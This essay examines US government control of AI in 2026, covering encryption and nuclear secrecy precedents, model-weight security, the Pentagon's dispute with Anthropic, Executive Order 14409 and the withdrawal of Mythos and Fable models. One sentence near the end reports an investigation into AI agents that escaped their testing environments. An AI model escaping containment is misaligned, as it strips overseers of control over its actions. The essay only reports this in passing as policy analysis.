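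Until the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Andreessen's company, Netscape, had to give most foreign customers a version of its browser with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. The domestic version used 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one of the 40-bit keys in about eight days with borrowed computers. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption code without a licence, and federal judges agreed that source code is speech. The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000, before the appeals court had finished with Bernstein's case. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use the old weak keys.

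Secrecy had a mixed record even inside the agencies. By 1973, British government mathematicians had invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. They kept it secret, but American academics published the same idea three years later. IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers in 1974 and agreed with the NSA to keep it secret, and academics didn't publish the technique until around 1990. So a mathematical method can stay secret for well over a decade if only a few people know it and all of them want it kept secret. Most of the failed attempts at secrecy were efforts to silence people who wanted to publish.

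### What the government could legally control

Whether the government can "classify AI" depends on what it wants to keep secret. That might be a published training algorithm, a method that a company has kept to itself, or the weights of a finished model.

Four kinds of law might apply. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for energy, and training an ordinary language model involves none of these. Ordinary classification is governed by a 2009 executive order, which lets officials classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, even if the invention is purely private. Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and explaining a method to a foreign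 colleague in California can count as an export. These controls generally exempt anything already published.

| | Published algorithm | Company's unpublished method | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | No | Only if it concerns nuclear weapons, material or energy | Possibly, if users can extract bomb designs |
| Ordinary classification | No | Only if the government owns or controls it, for example through a contract | Same as for the method |
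| Invention secrecy order | Too late to be useful | Only if the company applies for a patent | Very unlikely, since companies don't patent weights |
| Export controls | Generally no | Yes, if officials add it to the control list | Yes for closed weights; generally no once anyone can download them |

The official who told Horowitz "we can do that" was therefore wrong about published mathematics. Linear algebra, which Andreessen said he feared might become a state secret, is in university libraries. Congress would have to pass a law to extend the born secret doctrine to AI, and judges would face the free speech question that the Progressive case left open. The government has much more power over closed weights. A Biden administration rule of January 2025, since abandoned, would have restricted their export, and the Trump administration applied export controls to AI models in 2026.

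The Atomic Energy Act could still matter for models that can reveal nuclear weapon designs. Zhang and Henderson argue that open weights might themselves be born secret if anyone could retrieve such designs from them. With a closed model, whose developer can filter its outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. They also point out that Judge Warren inferred that the magazine had "reason to believe" in the danger largely because the material itself was dangerous. A developer that has publicly warned of nuclear risks might find it even harder to plead ignorance. No court has applied the Act to a model, so this is a prediction about how judges would reason. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

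### Plutonium, weights and chips

Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay that AI, unlike rare and hard-to-make plutonium, is "math and code" that anyone can learn from free courses and papers. He said a government would have to watch every computer in the world to contain it. Horowitz told AWG that the United States classified the bomb and the Russians still copied it, "exact part for part", so the secrecy did no good.

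Horowitz is right that the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design, which spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on. But the leak shows only that the design was poorly guarded. To show that secrecy achieved nothing, he would need to argue that publishing the design would not have given the Soviet Union the bomb any sooner. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two, which suggests that keeping the secret would have delayed the bomb by about that long. Even with the design, the Soviets had to find uranium and build reactors.

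Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, pressed the nuclear comparison in an argument with Andreessen on X in March 2024. When Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI, Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Confino (2024) reports in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* that Khosla called AI more serious for national security than the bomb had been, because the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China that it had to win. He considered hostile states a far bigger danger than AI itself, so he wanted American companies to develop it quickly, but he also wanted them to keep their best work to themselves.

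Andreessen accepted the comparison for the sake of argument. If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, then OpenAI ought to have security clearances, and internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Instead it had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He wrote that a Chinese spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB sticks into laptops, and he assumed that China was already downloading the American labs' research every night. "The conclusion is obvious: OpenAI must be immediately nationalized," he wrote, as quoted in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (Hetzner, 2024).

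Andreessen did not mean the post literally. In a follow-up, he called every part of it absurd, because "AI isn't nukes, it's math", and said that AI companies should not be nationalized, either openly or in effect. He was arguing that anyone who believed the Manhattan Project comparison would have to accept soldiers guarding AI companies and state ownership of them, and he expected Khosla to back away from that. He also wanted to embarrass OpenAI for giving up openness without becoming secure.

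Andreessen's joke works less well than he intended, because if Chinese spies were downloading everything each night, a listener could just as easily conclude that the labs needed better security. Khosla agreed that the leading labs needed tighter security and wanted the government to help provide it, but he did not concede that the government should own them. Defence contractors already work this way, with private shareholders and guarded buildings. Both investors had money at stake. Khosla's firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, and a16z has backed its competitors xAI and Mistral.

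Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an investment fund, took the comparison seriously in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and then speed up its own development. He found it implausible that the US government would leave such a technology to startups, and forecast some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, probably in partnership with the companies. He also argued that the labs were protecting their secrets so badly that they were in effect handing them to China. His deadline hasn't passed. Because the forecast is about how frightened officials will behave, it could come true even if Andreessen is right that such a project would be a mistake.

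The best reply to the plutonium argument is that "math and code" leaves out most of what a company needs to build a frontier model. The basic equations are public, but the weights, the chips and the engineers' unpublished know-how are not. A state can guard these without banning the teaching of linear algebra. For example, a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, and the US has restricted their sale to China since 2022.

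A model's weights are easier to steal than plutonium because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, but companies can slow the theft. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold it to one megabyte per second, a thief working over the network needs about 23 days to copy it all, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun using limits like this.

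Horowitz answered this in the July 2024 podcast by mocking the White House for apparently never having heard of distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so a competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions, without access to the weights. A company can block suspicious accounts, but it can't stop distillation completely while it sells access to the public. Guarding the weights therefore provides a lead of uncertain length. Guarding them as strictly as the Manhattan Project guarded its designs would also mean vetting the many foreign-born researchers in American labs, ending open-weight releases of frontier models, and paying for security that few startups could afford. These measures would leave AI to the two or three large companies that Andreessen says officials described to him.

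## Where accelerationists stood when the Trump administration controlled AI models

In 2026 the Trump administration punished an AI company for limiting military use of its models, restricted who could use two of them, began reviewing new models before release, and discussed owning part of the industry. Andreessen had endorsed Trump in July 2024 partly to prevent government control of AI, so his response to these actions is a test of whether he objects to all state control or only to control by his opponents. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* introduces him as an adviser to Trump on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a role that left him well placed to complain.

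### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract originally required the Pentagon to follow the same usage policy as every other customer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the Pentagon asked in January 2026 to replace that policy with permission for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted a guarantee that its models would not carry out mass surveillance of Americans or control weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon refused and threatened consequences, which observers took to include cancelling the contract, designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or forcing it to agree under the Defense Production Act. Biden's earlier use of the same Act, which only required reports, had angered a16z.

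Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced the supply-chain designation on 27 February. *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". The government normally uses such designations to keep out suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage, but it used this one against an American company over contract terms.

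Accelerationists mostly sided with the government. Sacks revived a 2024 podcast clip of Andreessen describing the Biden meetings and used it against Anthropic. The fullest defence came from Erik Torenberg, a partner at a16z. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), he asks the reader to imagine that in 1945 a venture-backed company called McBombalds, not the government, has built the atomic bomb. President Truman wants to buy two bombs to end the war with Japan. The company's chief, Robert Oppenheimer, will sell only a bomb with a switch that disarms it over populated areas, while McBombalds keeps its own arsenal and can turn the switch off. Torenberg argues that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic believes, the company is in Oppenheimer's position. Someone will have such weapons, he says, and "America is all we have" until critics explain why anyone other than the elected government should control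 them.

Torenberg defends state power with the same comparison that Andreessen ridiculed in 2024. He can say that he is only reasoning from Anthropic's beliefs, and a16z attributes the posts on its site to their individual authors. But in his last paragraphs he describes AI as something "all parties agree will define humanity's fate". That is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster, and it goes well beyond describing Anthropic's beliefs.

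The analogy also exaggerates what Anthropic withheld. McBombalds refuses the only use Truman wants the bomb for, whereas Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon and asked for two exceptions. The Pentagon could also buy from Anthropic's competitors, while Truman had no other supplier. Even if the analogy held, it wouldn't justify the penalty, because driving a superweapon's maker out of the military doesn't give the government the weapon. Officials seem to have noticed this problem. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes one group of them phasing out Anthropic's models while another tried to give more agencies access to its newest.

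David Ulevitch, another a16z partner, made a more general case in Semafor's *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind*. He described people who want those serving the country to have the best capabilities because they trust elected leaders, laws and oversight. This view of democracy is coherent, but it would have applied equally to Biden's officials.

Courts disagreed about the designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the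 ruling still stood in mid-November. The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every company that runs a closed model can influence it in this way. It would have less force against open-weight models, which a customer can run without the developer.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The administration's general turn towards control began in spring 2026 with Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Soon afterwards, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, saw the change as a sign that accelerationists were losing influence. Sacks had recently left his post as AI adviser for a seat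 on the same council as Andreessen.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in early June, which lets a developer submit a new model to the government up to 30 days before release. According to Techdirt, officials then test its hacking abilities against classified benchmarks and share the model with federal agencies and trusted companies. The White House would not disclose its criteria or name the models it meant to cover, although it reportedly excluded open models.

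a16z's own roadmap for Congress had accepted federal testing for dangerous capabilities, so the firm had no reason of principle to oppose a voluntary test. The secrecy is another matter. A startup can't prepare for an exam whose questions are classified, and a large company with cleared staff and a Washington office has a much better chance of finding out what officials want. This is a stronger case of the barrier to entry that a16z warned about than the reporting threshold in Biden's order.

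Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. In October the government still had not published the framework it drew up under the order. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public therefore did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He called it a "de facto" licensing system.

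Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner who was leaving his job as a White House AI adviser, said in the summer that Trump would never set up formal licensing. He also said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *AI #176 Part 2* that without formal licensing, the administration would keep choosing winners and losers at its own discretion. Krishnan's promise offers little comfort to a startup, because a licensing law would at least have to state its criteria, and a company could appeal if officials ignored them.

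### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Coinlive reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

The export control analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the legal basis was an "is-informed" letter from the department, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter also applied to foreigners inside the country, through a deemed export control. Biden's abandoned export rule had at least been public and covered the whole industry, whereas Trump's letter went to one company and restricted even remote use.

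For two weeks nobody outside the government could tell whether it was singling out Anthropic. Then, on 25 June, officials asked OpenAI not to release its GPT-5.6 model to the public and to let them approve each customer for an early version, according to mtslive's *6/25*. This was formally a request, and the export directive did not apply to GPT-5.6. Lee (2026) concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the treatment of Anthropic had become a policy for the industry. Techdirt quoted Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's original AI policy, as saying that the administration did not know what would satisfy it. He expected officials to keep refusing general release until they had a standard.

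The government restored access in stages. By 27 June it had allowed about 100 American companies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos. It then lifted the export controls, as Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) reported on 2 July.

Andreessen responded in June with a long satirical post on X that mocked arguments on both sides of AI regulation. He joked that today's regulators would have banned horse-drawn carriages, and he portrayed safety rules as a way to create a vast compliance industry. In late June he posted against gatekeeping access to models. But he also criticized people who had warned about AI. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz (2026) names Andreessen and his a16z colleague Martin Casado among those blaming the warnings for the new policy. Mowshowitz says Andreessen also told him "you got what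 you wanted", then deleted the post.

The posts against gatekeeping count in Andreessen's favour because they fit what he wrote in 2023 and opposed a policy of the president he advises. But they appeared at about the time the restrictions reached OpenAI, an a16z investment, so they are weaker evidence that he would defend a competitor on principle. Anthropic is also a political opponent, whose money supported the other side in the 2026 campaigns.

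The restrictions probably set the United States back less in the race with China than accelerationists feared. Mowshowitz put the American lead at roughly nine months. If approval takes two months, the public gets each model two months late and the lead in released models falls to seven months. The companies keep developing the next model during the wait, so the lead doesn't shrink further with each release. Longer delays would be more serious, and even short ones could ruin a startup that had built its product around a withdrawn model.

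### Public stakes and the Super Intelligence Force

Government ownership ought to offend accelerationists more than testing, since it gives officials a financial reason to favour some firms over others. Trump suggested in 2026 that the government might take a percentage of AI companies, as it already had with the chipmaker Intel, but he named no legal authority for doing so. Fortune reported in July that OpenAI itself wanted the government to take a 5% stake in it. A company that sells the state a share gets a powerful protector that its smaller competitors lack. This is a plainer example of an established firm seeking protection than anything in California's bills.

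In October Trump named four officials to lead what he called the Super Intelligence Force: the intelligence director Jay Clayton, the Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former a16z partner. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, noted that the body had no budget or authority in law and answered to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job was to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and the public. Ferguson was meanwhile investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments.

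Leading AI companies had also signed a one-page safety accord with Trump, which set no penalties or deadlines. One signatory was Meta, where Andreessen sits on the board. In June, according to reports cited by Techdirt, officials had been furious that Meta would not let them review its models before release. Even though the accord formally demands little, a company that depends on the goodwill of an official who is also investigating the industry may find it hard to refuse an informal request.

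Andreessen and a16z appear to have said nothing in public against the stakes or the Force, although Andreessen had publicly described his private meetings with Biden's officials. Their silence doesn't prove approval, since an adviser may object in private.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. This divided the accelerationists, who supported open models but also wanted to beat China.

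a16z has a practical reason to resist a ban. In 2025 Casado estimated that about 80% of the startups building on open models used Chinese ones, and those startups would have to pay more or accept a weaker model. For Verdon, the founder of e/acc, opposition to central control doesn't settle the matter. A ban would let Washington decide which models Americans may run, while heavy reliance on Chinese developers could give Beijing influence over what those models tell people. Sacks had taken a third position on China as Trump's adviser, arguing for looser controls on selling it advanced chips.

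Mowshowitz thought the government could stop most American use of open models by pressuring companies with a business presence, but could not stop a skilled person from running a Chinese model at home or renting a server in China. He also expected open models to match Mythos's hacking abilities within about a year. If he is right, strict review of American closed models will protect the public for a limited time and then mainly burden the companies that submit to it. That gives accelerationists a good argument against relying on review alone. It also weakens their case for leaving open models entirely unregulated, since nobody can recall a dangerous one after release.

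The plan that emerged in November 2026 was milder and relied on warnings to users. Someone who opposes bans can accept a warning, and a16z had already agreed in its roadmap that developers should disclose who built a powerful model. A warning wouldn't stop a criminal from hacking with the model, but it could help a hospital worried about hidden flaws in the software it chooses.

### Whether the accelerationists were inconsistent

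Masnick thinks the events of 2026 show that Andreessen and Horowitz cared about access to power all along. He argued in Techdirt on 29 June that Trump had imposed a worse version of what they accused Biden of planning, and said he had heard only "crickets" from them. His main evidence comes from Jason Calacanis, another technology investor, who was asked why his peers were so upset about Biden and so tolerant of Trump. Calacanis answered, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." He explained that business people would rather flatter a president and shape his policy than be ignored.

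Calacanis was describing a general attitude in Silicon Valley and said he wasn't giving his own view, so his remarks don't establish what Andreessen thinks. "Crickets" also overstates the silence, given Andreessen's posts that month. Masnick's claim that neither founder had publicly regretted the endorsement is better supported. Andreessen criticized the restrictions but blamed people outside the government, although Trump's officials had imposed them.

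A defender could say that these positions follow from one principle, that the state may use AI for any lawful purpose but may not stop private people from using it. That would explain why a16z's partners backed the Pentagon and Andreessen opposed the restrictions in June. It doesn't explain their support for the government after the designation, because by then the government was punishing a company for the terms on which it offered to sell, which goes beyond choosing what to buy. Someone who held this principle also could not stay silent about public stakes.

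Mowshowitz argues that accelerationists helped cause the crackdown. Until shortly before it, Andreessen and Sacks had insisted that AI models would become interchangeable commodities and that the government needed no rules. In his account, officials therefore had little expertise and no agreed procedure when Mythos alarmed them, so they improvised. He compares blaming the people who had warned about AI for the crackdown to blaming those who warned about Covid-19 in January 2020 for the badly planned lockdowns that March. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, also takes the June directive as evidence that the country needed a more stable system of regulation.

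The charge is plausible, though it attributes a lot to two men. Trump had revoked Biden's order, and a statute would not have removed his power over exports. But with a published standard, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and a court could have compared the government's decision with that standard. Mowshowitz admits that his own record is a little awkward here, because three weeks earlier he had cautiously accepted Executive Order 14409 as better than the alternatives.

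Accelerationists reply that the AI companies invited government control by describing their products as dangerous and demanding regulation. This argument has some merit, since Anthropic itself presented Mythos as too dangerous for immediate general release and should have expected officials to believe it. But the government also had its own evidence, because the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. And as mtslive objected, OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for limited powers under defined rules, like those the aviation authority has over aircraft. That is different from asking officials to decide case by case what to allow.

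Thierer is an example of someone who opposes government control whoever is in charge. He had already criticized federal stakes in AI companies. In June, he said that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic" and warned about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The restrictions on OpenAI ten days later suggest that he was partly wrong about the motive, but his objection didn't depend on it. He was also defending Anthropic even though it wants far more regulation than he does.
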